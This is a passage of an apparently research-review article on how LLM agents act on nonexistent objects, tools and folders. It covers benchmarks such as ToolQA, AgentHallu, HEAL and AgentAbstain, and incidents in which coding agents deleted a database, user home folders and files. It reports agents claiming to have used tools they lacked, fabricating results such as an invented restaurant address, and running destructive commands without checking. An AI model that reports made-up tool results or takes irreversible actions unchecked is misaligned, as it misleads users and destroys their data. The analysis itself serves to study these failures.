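| ScienceWorld | 55.5 / 64.0 | 40.3 / 45.0 | 25.6 / 33.6 |

An ablation, which tests parts of a system separately, suggests that the plan alone helped little. In ScienceWorld with Llama-3.1-8B, adding the four subgoals to ReflAct's prompt raised success by 1.9 points, or four tasks out of 211. Telling the agent to judge its progress against the current subgoal added another 6.1 points. Each figure comes from a single run.

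A fixed plan can't be corrected if it leaves out a step. In a task to melt caesium, one subgoal was to "increase the temperature", and the agent found a furnace but never used it. It succeeded with a plan that included an instruction to apply heat. Jung and Jung conclude that a plan should name the necessary operation, but a similarly vague plan worked for mercury, so the wording may not fully explain the failure.

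*ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets each subgoal only after the agent has finished the previous one. For each subgoal, a language model writes the conditions that must hold, for example that the mug is hot. Ordinary software reads the game's replies and keeps a list of current facts, including where the agent is and what it holds. After every action, a small trained classifier decides whether the facts support each condition, contradict it or leave it open. The agent moves on when the facts support all the conditions. A contradiction or a rejected action triggers a prompt to correct the mistake. In the boiling task, such a list would have shown that the agent wasn't holding any lead.

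Zou and colleagues tested ProLoop on 134 ALFWorld tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage of valid actions.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with no written reasoning | 57.7 / 82.0 | 84.3 / 94.5 |
| ReAct | 83.6 / 93.2 | 87.1 / 96.9 |
| HiAgent, which organises its history by subgoal | 69.9 / 94.5 | 89.3 / 97.6 |
| AdaPlanner, which revises a plan using feedback | 75.6 / 91.9 | 92.5 / 97.3 |
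| ProLoop | 96.5 / 98.2 | 97.5 / 99.0 |

ProLoop had the highest success rate with both models. Of the older methods, AdaPlanner was 8 points behind ReAct with Qwen3-14B but more than 5 points ahead with GPT-5.6. With Qwen3-14B, AdaPlanner used 8,422 tokens per task, compared with 54,713 for ReAct and 25,191 for ProLoop. AdaPlanner may benefit from a stronger model because the model makes better first guesses about a household, or because it makes better use of errors when it revises the plan. The success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

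Removing the progress checks from ProLoop lowered its success rate with Qwen3-14B from 96.5% to 85.1%. Replacing the short summary of each subgoal with its full history lowered success to 92.5%. With both changes, success was 83.6%, the same as ReAct, so setting subgoals one at a time brought no visible gain on its own. When a language model replaced the trained classifier in judging the conditions, success was 86.6%, so listing the facts wasn't enough on its own either.

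The version without progress checks read every result and decided for itself when a subgoal was complete, so it also shows how often an agent misjudges its own progress. It moved on too early in 16.1% of cases, too late in 11.9%, and not at all in 3.3%. ProLoop moved on late in 1.3% of cases and never early. But ProLoop's classifier was trained on ALFWorld, a game whose replies are easy for software to read. Meeting minutes would be much harder to turn into a reliable list of facts.

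Neither of the two newer studies compares fixed subgoals with subgoals set one at a time while keeping everything else the same. The closest test is by Oota and colleagues, who found that revising the rest of the plan after each step helped on household tasks. In both newer studies, most of the measured gain came from checking progress against a subgoal, regardless of when the model wrote it.

### Similar examples in the prompt

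An older objection is that ReAct's success in ALFWorld came from its examples. The original prompt included two worked examples of the same type of task the agent had to do. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) changed the examples and measured the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Original prompt | Thoughts moved to the start | One example from another task type | Both from another task type |
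|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 6.6 |

The last column is strong evidence that these models depended on similar examples. The second column is evidence that thoughts don't have to alternate with actions, at least for the GPT models. The agents still read the result of every action, so neither column is evidence against feedback. Moving the thoughts to the start also meant rewriting them. "Now I find a spraybottle (2)" became "Once I find a spraybottle", which, much like a placeholder, describes a future result without assuming where the spraybottle will be.

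In another test, Verma and colleagues replaced names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", but left the game unchanged. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 27.6% to 1.6% and GPT-4's from 23.3% to 13.3%, while the other two models' scores changed much less. The models may have done worse because they copied names from the examples into a world that didn't contain them. Those names would be hallucinated entities, but Verma and colleagues didn't count them.

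The objection carries less weight for current models. Huang and colleagues' prompts contain no worked examples, yet agents choosing actions directly solved 98% to 100% of the simplified ALFWorld problems. But those problems only involve moving one object, and the tasks in the 2024 study also include heating, cooling and cleaning.

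## Errors found in transcripts and in products

Researchers have labelled several sets of agent transcripts by hand, though mostly with broader categories than hallucinated entities. Their labels suggest that models invent far fewer facts when they have tools. When agents with tools make errors, they more often put a wrong value in a call than call a tool that doesn't exist. Some accidents with commercial products are clear cases of hallucinated entities, in which agents acted on a missing folder or searched for an item that didn't exist.

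### ReAct's labelled transcripts

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the stepwise method of the same name, which is used in many of the comparisons so far. They ran it on PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, and gave it three actions for answering HotpotQA questions. `search` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if no page had that exact name. `lookup` returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, and `finish` submitted an answer.

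They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning and answers from memory. They made the chain-of-thought prompt by removing the actions and results from the same six worked examples. They sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method and labelled the 200 transcripts by hand.

| Final answer | Label | ReAct | Reasoning without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
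| Correct | Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Correct | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Incorrect | Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Incorrect | Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Incorrect | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Incorrect | Right answer in different words | 29% | 28% |

The difference in hallucination is far too large to be chance among the incorrect answers, but it could easily be chance among the correct ones, where 3 transcripts with ReAct and 7 without tools contained hallucinations. Weighting these rates by each method's accuracy gives an estimate that about 44% of all answers contained hallucinated reasoning or facts without tools, compared with under 2% with ReAct.

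The 0% applies only to the 50 sampled failures and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The labels for incorrect answers add up to roughly 100%, so each transcript seems to have received only one label. If a search found nothing and the model then made up a fact, the transcript may have been labeled only as a search failure.

ReAct was nevertheless slightly less accurate on HotpotQA, with 27.4% of answers matching exactly, against 29.4% without tools. Over a quarter of the answers marked wrong were right but worded differently. Counting them as correct would raise the scores to about 48% and 49%, which are practically equal. ReAct invented fewer facts, but useless searches and reasoning errors, including loops, offset that gain. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct was more accurate, at 60.9% against 56.3%.

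The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it gave no answer within seven steps, taking the most common of 21 answers from the model's memory. Taking the most common answer from memory every time scored 33.4%. The combined method relies on memory when searching has failed, so it may bring back some of the invented facts that ReAct avoided. Yao and colleagues did not label the combined method's transcripts.

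The table compares an agent that has tools with a model that has none, and neither plans its calls ahead, so it is not evidence that an agent should see each result before planning the next step. An agent that plans ahead with placeholders might invent just as few facts, because it also answers from retrieved text, as ReWOO's Solver does. Xu and colleagues later labelled failed runs from both ReAct and ReWOO on the same test, but their labels mainly concerned reasoning, searches and token limits. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 labelling with both kinds of planner.

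Yao and colleagues also include an example in which tool results were not enough. In ALFWorld, an agent that did not write out thoughts had to find a pepper shaker. The transcript already showed that there was none in sink basin 1, but the agent kept issuing commands as if there were.

### Errors that remain when agents have tools

A model may remember the answers to HotpotQA questions, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent uses its tools properly. *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,530 questions meant to be answerable only with tools. Its data include recent flight records, daily coffee prices and 9,494 diary entries for fictional people. Without tools, ChatGPT correctly answered 5.6% of the easy questions and 2.0% of the hard ones.

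Zhuang and colleagues tested two agents that had tools. Chameleon, which plans its tool calls without reading any results, answered 10.6% of the easy questions and 1.9% of the hard ones. ReAct, which reads the results and ran on GPT-3.5, answered 36.8% and 8.2%. Chameleon's plans often contained impossible actions or left out arguments, and Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback. On school mathematics, where reading a result seldom changes the plan, Chameleon scored 27% and ReAct 23%. These results are consistent with feedback helping agents look things up, but the two systems differ in other ways, and there is no count of the errors in Chameleon's plans.

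There is such a count for ReAct. Zhuang and colleagues went through several hundred of its errors by hand.

| Error | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arguments in a tool call | 45% | 48% |
| Wrong data source | 18% | 7% |
| Record too long for the model | 11% | 17% |
| Impossible action, often a call to a tool that doesn't exist | 9% | 9% |
| Failure to understand a result | 7% | 1% |
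| Poor search results | 6% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 5% | 7% |

The last row covers tool results that the agent made up, so it is not the rate of hallucinated entities. Invented tools are counted under impossible actions, and invented values under wrong arguments. The wrong-arguments row probably also includes many simple formatting mistakes, so the table gives no total for invented names. Choosing the wrong data source is closer to naming a real but wrong entity. The agent often searched the diaries to answer questions about flights or coffee prices, perhaps because all three sources contain dates.

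Two of the printed transcripts show feedback working and failing in the same setting. In the first, the agent needed the average coffee price over a period. It asked the database for a value called `AVG(Close)`, which doesn't exist, and the tool returned an error. In response to the error, the agent wrote a proper database query with a different tool and got the right answer.

In the second, the agent had to calculate the price change between two dates. It tried to select the row for the later date, but the tool returned an error message with an instruction to modify the condition. The agent's next thought was "We have successfully filtered the data (1 rows)", which is nearly word for word the message this tool returns when a filter works. It then requested the closing price and received 118.0, presumably from data left over from an earlier step. It treated this as the price on the later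 date and answered 23.75, when the correct answer was 10.5. The error message was accurate and came directly before the false thought, so the agent had all the feedback it needed.

Models seem to call non-existent tools more often when they have many tools to keep track of. *HAMMR* (2024) compared one general ReAct agent for questions about images with a hierarchy of more specialised agents, and examined 240 wrong answers from across its systems. Most of the general agent's badly formed calls went to tools that didn't exist. The paper suggests that the agent's long prompt may have confused the model about which tools it had. The general agent also often made assumptions about an image without using a tool to inspect it, so there was no tool result that could correct them.

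Invented tool names had not disappeared by 2026. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes an agent whose training penalised wrong tool names and whose software checked names during each run. In 200 of its failures, the researchers found these errors:

- wrong argument values in 39%, mainly badly formatted IDs and dates
- missing tool calls in 26%
- incomplete final answers in 21%
- invented tool names in 9%

The paper describes the 9% as a drop from about 8%, which can't be right unless the two figures measure different things, so the trend is unclear. The order of the errors is more informative, and it is consistent with filters like Iyer's catching invented tools more easily than wrong values. However, an ID in the wrong format may have come from a real tool result, so the 39% is not a count of invented values.

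*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long and varied tasks, also reports that models called tools by the wrong names, and attributes this to hallucination or forgetting. Most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors, and the relationship was strongest for GPT-5. The errors may have caused some of the failures, but difficult tasks could also cause both.

### Finding the step where a hallucination began

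A wrong name at one step often causes trouble only later. For example, an agent might write the wrong name, "Anna Becker", in its plan, but the error becomes visible only when it sends the email four steps later. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find the step where an error began. The study collected 693 transcripts from seven agent systems, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The tasks ranged from general knowledge and mathematics to using software tools, and the transcripts averaged 7.6 steps.

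They defined the responsible step, t*, as the earliest one whose correction would lead to the right answer:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τₜ) = y* }

Here τ is the transcript, y(τ) is its answer and y* is the correct answer. τₜ is the run that would have followed if the agent had got step t right. In practice, AI experts read the transcripts and traced each error to its origin, with suggestions from language models.

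This definition of hallucination covers much more than hallucinated entities. It counts any plausible but wrong final answer, including one caused by an arithmetic mistake, but excludes an invented name that did not affect the answer. By this definition, 443 of the transcripts contained a hallucination and 250 did not.

Liu and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into five categories and 14 subcategories. The table shows the percentage of cases in each category where models found the responsible step. The average covers five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

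| Category | What it covers | Random guess | Average | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Non-existent or misleading facts, unsuitable subgoals | 9.6 | 26.9 | 25.4 | 31.3 |
| Retrieval | Inaccurate searches, false sources, wrong summaries | 8.8 | 34.6 | 45.1 | 26.8 |
| Reasoning | Wrong inferences and calculations | 10.3 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
| Human interaction | False information from the user | 7.4 | 47.9 | 50.7 | 39.7 |
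| Tool use | Wrong arguments; missing, conflicting or unnecessary calls | 7.2 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| All | | 8.7 | 35.7 | 41.1 | 32.7 |

An invented name could fall under planning, retrieval or tool use, depending on where it first appeared. Tool-use errors were by far the hardest for models to locate, and GPT-5 did worse on them than random guessing. The average score for this category was 11.6%, and the best was 19.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's abstract appears to give the average as the best model's score. Smaller and open models did little better than chance overall.

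Tool-use errors seem no less clear to people than other errors. Before discussing their disagreements, the human annotators agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases overall and in 85.4% of the tool-use tasks, the highest figure for any type of task. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble tracking the state of the environment. To see that a tool call's argument is wrong, a model may have to work out which files or records existed at that point, and the sentence containing the error can look reasonable.

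Errors were also harder to locate in longer transcripts. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of transcripts with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first hallucination raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini-2.5-Pro's 41.1%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

These scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary transcripts, because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, judge each transcript and removed those on which all four agreed. They also removed runs that ended without an answer. Because of this filtering, the share of hallucinated transcripts in the set can't serve as an error rate. Newer models may well be better at finding the errors, but researchers could not have relied on automatic labels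 from 2025 models to count invented names, which may be one reason direct counts are so rare.

### A missing folder

Like other documented cases, accidents with products show that a failure can happen, but not how common it is.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* concerns Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant that can run commands on a user's computer. In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. A fuller account in the AI Incident Database describes how the agent lost his files:

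1. The agent correctly pointed out that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, so there was no new folder.
3. The agent took the step as completed and began moving the files.
4. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to undo them failed.

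The moves probably didn't return errors. If a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command may give the file the folder's name instead. Each file then replaces the one before it, which would explain why only one file was left.

The agent had reason to use the folder's name because it had just tried to create the folder, but no tool result showed that the attempt had worked. Similarly, the ScienceWorld agent saw a cup of lead and went on as if it were holding the cup. Both agents treated an intended step as finished.

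Stepwise planning allowed the agent to check for the problem but didn't require it to. Listing the parent folder's contents after step 2 would have been enough to reveal the problem, and would have taken very little effort compared with the loss. Software that stops whenever a command returns an error could also have prevented the accident, if this command did return one.

### An item from another game

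Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a longer-lasting mistake. Joel Zhang, a developer who doesn't work for Google, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink bought from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants a special item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original.

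At several points, the agent playing Pokémon Blue acted as if it needed the TEA. The name came from the model's memory of a different version of the game, and nothing in Pokémon Blue supported it. The agent spent many hours trying to find the item or give it to the guard, even though it read new information from the game after every action.

The game had no way of telling the agent that there was no TEA. The agent could only fail to find it, and a failed search of one place is weak evidence that something exists nowhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent starts out 95% sure that an item exists and thinks it equally likely to be in any of the places it could search. After it has searched a fraction f of them without success, the probability that the item exists should be

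0.95(1 − f) / (0.95(1 − f) + 0.05)

This gives 90% after half the places have been searched and still 66% after nine-tenths. A file search that returns "no such file" shows in one step that the file doesn't exist, but an agent exploring a large world may have to search nearly all of it. The agent must also remember where it has already looked, or it can't accumulate evidence across searches.

### False beliefs in an agent's notes

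Zhang's agent played far too long for a model to keep a full record. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns, it compressed the older summaries further. The agent also kept a list of goals. If "find the TEA" got into the goals and the summaries, the agent would read it again at every later step.

*Gemini 2.5* calls misinformation in the agent's context "context poisoning" and reports that it can take a very long time to undo. The agent could fixate on an impossible goal and repeat the same false statement despite what happened in the game. In one example, it planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping a guard would move. A summary may worsen the problem by leaving out where a statement came from. Once the original record is gone, a guess from the model's memory can look just like something the game displayed.

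To catch these errors, every 25 turns a second copy of Gemini read the same record as the main agent, criticised the agent's performance and tried to point out hallucinations. The report lists this critic as one of the causes of the agent's fixations. The critic could contribute to them because it read the same summaries and goals, had the same memory of other Pokémon games, and had no separate source to check them against.

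Ordinary software in the harness also kept a map of the game. It added each square only after the agent had explored it and took the terrain type from the game's data, so invented squares could not get onto the map. The goals and summaries had no such protection because the model wrote them itself. ProLoop's list of facts in ALFWorld has the same protection as the map.

For a second run, the prompt told the model to act as a new player and disregard what it knew about the game's events and item locations. This appears to have partly worked, since the agent avoided several of the earlier hallucinations. It may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge, which the report suggests hurt its performance in a few critical places. With only two runs, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the prompt.

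### Deleted data in 2026

Two more recent accidents involved things that existed but that the agent misidentified. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. One call to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and its backups in nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway later restored the data, as it confirmed in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

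When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had assumed the wrong scope for the operation and had guessed instead of checking. This fits the facts but is weak evidence about the cause, because a model explaining its actions afterwards writes a plausible account from the record, which may not describe what actually produced the call. The deletion succeeded, so the agent received no error that could have stopped it, and the first tool result to reveal the mistake would have come after the data was gone.

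The other case involves Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex, about "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files. Most commonly, the model had tried to change `$HOME`, a variable that normally points to the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real `$HOME` by mistake. One possible reason is that a variable changed in one command often returns to its old value in the next. An agent that reused the variable without checking it would then delete the personal folder. Printing the variable first would have shown which folder it pointed to. Most of these deletions happened when Codex had full access to the computer, with no sandbox limiting which files it could change and no automatic review of its commands.

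## Tests in which the object or tool does not exist

The Gemini CLI agent lost its user's files by moving them to a folder that didn't exist. Researchers can create such situations by removing an object or tool that a task needs and checking whether the model uses it anyway. Their tests suggest that feedback solves only part of the problem. Even when feedback shows that something is missing, the agent must still report that it can't do the task. Many models instead use the missing object or tool anyway, or substitute something else.

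### Household tasks with missing objects

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models household tasks for a robot. Each prompt described a task in ordinary words and listed the objects in the scene. The model had to turn the task into goals for planning software, such as having the soap inside the washing machine and the machine switched on.

The researchers took existing prompts for two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and created mismatches between task and scene in four ways:

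- They mentioned objects in the task that it didn't need and the scene didn't contain, as in "Be sure not to bump into the printer."
- They removed an object that the task needed from the scene.
- They renamed objects in the scene, so that a task about a bucket came with a list containing a pail.
- They swapped the whole scene for an unrelated one, which left none of the objects the task needed.

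This gave 2,574 prompts. The main measure is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the scene:

C = (mentioned objects missing from the scene) / (all mentioned objects)

If a plan mentions soap, a table and a washing machine, and only the washing machine is missing from the scene, C is one third. C measures hallucinated entities more directly than ReflAct's rate of rejected actions, which also includes badly timed and badly worded commands. The table gives C for VirtualHome as a percentage.

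| Model | Unmodified | Extra objects in task | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | No needed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.6 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
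| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

All of these models rarely mentioned missing objects when the task fitted the scene. When the scene had none of the needed objects, the rate of such mentions rose from 3.7% to 38.5% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 0.0% to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The larger models mostly ignored extra objects, but GPT-4o did hardly better than Llama-3-8B when all the needed objects were missing.

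A second measure is the share of deliberately missing objects that appear in the model's output. It was 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the scenes that contained none of the needed objects, well above the 6.0% in the table. One possible reason is that a refusal such as "there is no phone" also mentions the phone. The two measures differ even more in BEHAVIOR, where Gemma-2-9B scored 73.1% on the first and 19.7% on the second, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the differences between conditions.

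In many of these prompts the user had named the missing object, so the model didn't make up the name. Its mistake was to treat the object as present when the list of objects didn't include it. Some models also invented identifiers. When the task was to put books in a carton and the scene had no books, one model wrote goals for two fully hallucinated entities, `book.n.01_1` and `book.n.01_2`, whose identifiers follow the numbering of the real objects. Other errors were milder. A model that writes "bucket" for a listed pail has the right object but uses a name that software may reject. A goal of not touching a missing printer also counts as an error, even though the robot will almost certainly achieve it.

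The models wrote their goals once, from a scene description they already had, without exploring the scene or carrying out the plan. The description therefore resembles a tool result that arrives before planning starts. The test checks whether the model's goals are consistent with it, and stepwise planning depends on the same consistency with tool results.

### Telling the model what is missing

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested feedback directly by showing three of the smaller models their first answers and asking for revisions. They used either a general message, which stated only that the response was inconsistent with the scene, or a specific one, which listed the missing objects in the form "The scene does not contain {objects}". The table shows C without feedback, with the general message and with the specific one.

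| Model | Extra objects in task | Needed object removed | No needed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25.6 → 9.0 → 2.3 | 20.4 → 10.9 → 7.9 | 38.5 → 19.4 → 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.1 → 10.3 → 4.4 | 31.7 → 17.6 → 11.5 | 52.6 → 38.8 → 38.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 26.4 → 12.1 → 2.0 | 36.6 → 21.4 → 18.7 | 50.6 → 18.9 → 20.8 |

Feedback lowered the share in every case. The specific message almost eliminated the extra objects, but it was much less effective when the scene had nothing the task needed. In those cases, 17% to 38% of the objects in the revised plans were still missing from the scene, and naming the missing objects helped little more than the general message. On the second measure, 25% to 42% of the missing objects still appeared in the revised plans after the specific message, compared with 5% or less of the extra objects.

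The likely explanation is how much of the plan remains after the correction. A model can delete the printer from a plan for shelving books and still have a complete plan. In a scene with only a table and a plate, deleting every missing object from a laundry plan leaves nothing. The model should then return an empty plan or refuse, but the models tended to write another plan.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this a fundamental inability to recognise impossible tasks. That claim goes further than their data, since the share of missing objects fell by more than half for two of the three models. Both messages included the instruction to "refine your answer" but not the option to refuse. A message with that option might have worked better. The larger models, which the researchers left out of the feedback test, might also have done better.

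Without any correction, the models sometimes wrote that an object was missing but still included it. In the printed examples, two small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering that the washing machine was not on the list, then that the task implied it, and included it. Written reasoning didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash either. When the VirtualHome scene contained none of the needed objects, the model's share of missing objects was 36.0% with reasoning on and 18.4% with it off.

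### Substitutes for the missing object

A plan can be wrong even when every object in it exists. In one published example, a model was asked to turn on the washing machine in a scene that had only a bathroom and a shower, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. Another model, asked to pick up a cat, wrote that there was no cat and that it would pick up some clothes instead. A third, asked to wax the dust off a vehicle, wrote goals for dusting a bed and a door.

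These substitutes exist but are the wrong choice, like Anna Becker in accounts. The planning software would accept the shower, and the robot could turn it on without error. A check that every object exists would pass all three plans.

Models often substituted available objects for missing ones. Chakraborty and colleagues counted the refusals and empty plans among VirtualHome answers that mentioned no missing objects. In scenes with none of the needed objects, every answer should have been one or the other, but the share was 73.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and 17.3% for Mistral Large. The remaining plans set goals for whatever objects were there. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 6.0% in the first table therefore makes it look safer than it was.

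When only one needed object was missing, these models refused 3% to 20% of the time. The researchers count refusal as correct here too, but that is debatable, because a robot without soap can still load the machine and tell its owner that the soap has run out.

Mismatches of this kind are probably not rare in ordinary use. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that people might ask a household robot and found missing or unclear information in 32.4% of them. In one example, a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and the robot answers that it is dry without having been in the bathroom.

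### Tools that do not exist

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built Lumos, ran a similar test with tools in *The Reasoning Trap*. They selected 296 tools and wrote two requests for each that a model could not answer correctly from memory.

In the no-tool test, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has no tools. In the wrong-tool test, the user describes a task and the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model claims or uses a tool it doesn't have, uses the irrelevant one, or makes up an answer. DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies.

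One request was for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, using a tool called `get_restaurant_address`. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. A harness can reject a call to an invented tool, as Iyer's filter does, but here the model made no call and wrote the supposed result as ordinary text, so there was no error message to feed back to it.

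Yin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training a model to reason makes this worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that required several tool calls, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. One copy of the model learned to call tools directly, and another learned to write out its reasoning first. The researchers then tried two remedies on the second copy. The last column gives the average reward on tool tasks, where higher is better.

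| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tool (%) | Wrong tool (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| Same, with an instruction not to use unlisted tools | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| Same, with further training to admit a missing tool | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

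The model that reasoned first doubled its skill at using tools, but almost always invented something when it had no tools. General damage to the model doesn't explain this, because its ability to follow ordinary instructions hardly changed. Its score on one standard test fell from 62.4 to 59.8. Training on school mathematics without tools also raised both hallucination rates.

The researchers attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. That may be right, but the copy trained with reasoning also learned more. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with only 0.06 for the copy trained without reasoning. The training tasks could also matter. All of them were solvable with the tools provided, so a copy that learned more from them would also have learned more strongly to assume that there is always a tool to call.

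The instruction not to use unlisted tools had almost no effect. The further training, on pairs of replies, worked better. It taught the model to prefer an honest admission when the tool was missing, and a correct call over a needless refusal when the tool was available. However, the model lost about half of its gain in reward and still made things up more often than before any of the training. *The Reasoning Trap* describes such a trade-off as unavoidable, but the evidence comes from tests of one training method on one small model.

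Larger models had much lower rates. The next table compares versions without and with reasoning, in per cent.

| Model | No tool | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary and reasoning versions | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi-K2, ordinary and reasoning versions | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

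Several of these differences are small enough that each could be due to chance. But the rate was higher with reasoning in all eight pairs of models the researchers compared, on both tests, so the direction is convincing. The increase from 34.8% to 90.2% is not typical of large models.

The wrong-tool rates are high partly because of the prompt. Its instructions for the reasoning models were to think first "and then conduct function calling", which encouraged them to call the one tool available. The tests also end after a single reply. A model that called the calculator for a question about the weather might well have detected its mistake after receiving the result.

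### Agents whose tool is missing or keeps failing

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole tasks with real tool results. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change that makes the second impossible or unwise to complete. The agent should act in the first and refuse or ask the user a question in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

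There are eight kinds of change, including missing details, contradictory instructions and risky requests. Two of them bear directly on missing things:

- The agent lacks a tool that the task needs, which it can tell from the list of tools before it starts.
- A necessary tool returns an error every time and no other tool can replace it. The agent can learn this only from feedback.

Software checked whether the agent had taken the action in question, such as sending an email or cancelling a booking, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent's final message was a refusal or a question. To pass, the agent had to get both the action and the message right. For information-only tasks, the result depended only on the final message.

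The first number in each table cell is the percentage of pairs in which the agent handled both tasks correctly. The second is the percentage in which it stopped on the other task, counting only pairs in which it did the ordinary task correctly.

| Model | Tool missing | Tool keeps failing | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7 / 100.0 | 49.2 / 60.3 | 59.5 / 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0 / 100.0 | 66.3 / 96.2 | 59.4 / 77.6 |
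| GPT-5.5 | 75.4 / 77.8 | 76.1 / 92.9 | 52.5 / 59.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.4 / 68.3 | 58.3 / 100.0 | 42.9 / 59.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.4 / 85.5 | 25.1 / 31.0 | 41.4 / 50.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9 / 52.4 | 62.0 / 68.3 | 39.7 / 43.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6 / 57.2 | 41.1 / 46.4 | 36.9 / 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.0 / 47.5 | 62.3 / 81.0 | 33.0 / 40.9 |

Across the 17 models, a missing tool was the easiest of the eight problems, with 67% of pairs correct on average. When they could do the ordinary task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 always stopped if a tool was missing, which is much better than the small models did in *The Reasoning Trap*. GPT-5.5 still went ahead in more than a fifth of such cases. Newer models have since replaced all three and may score higher.

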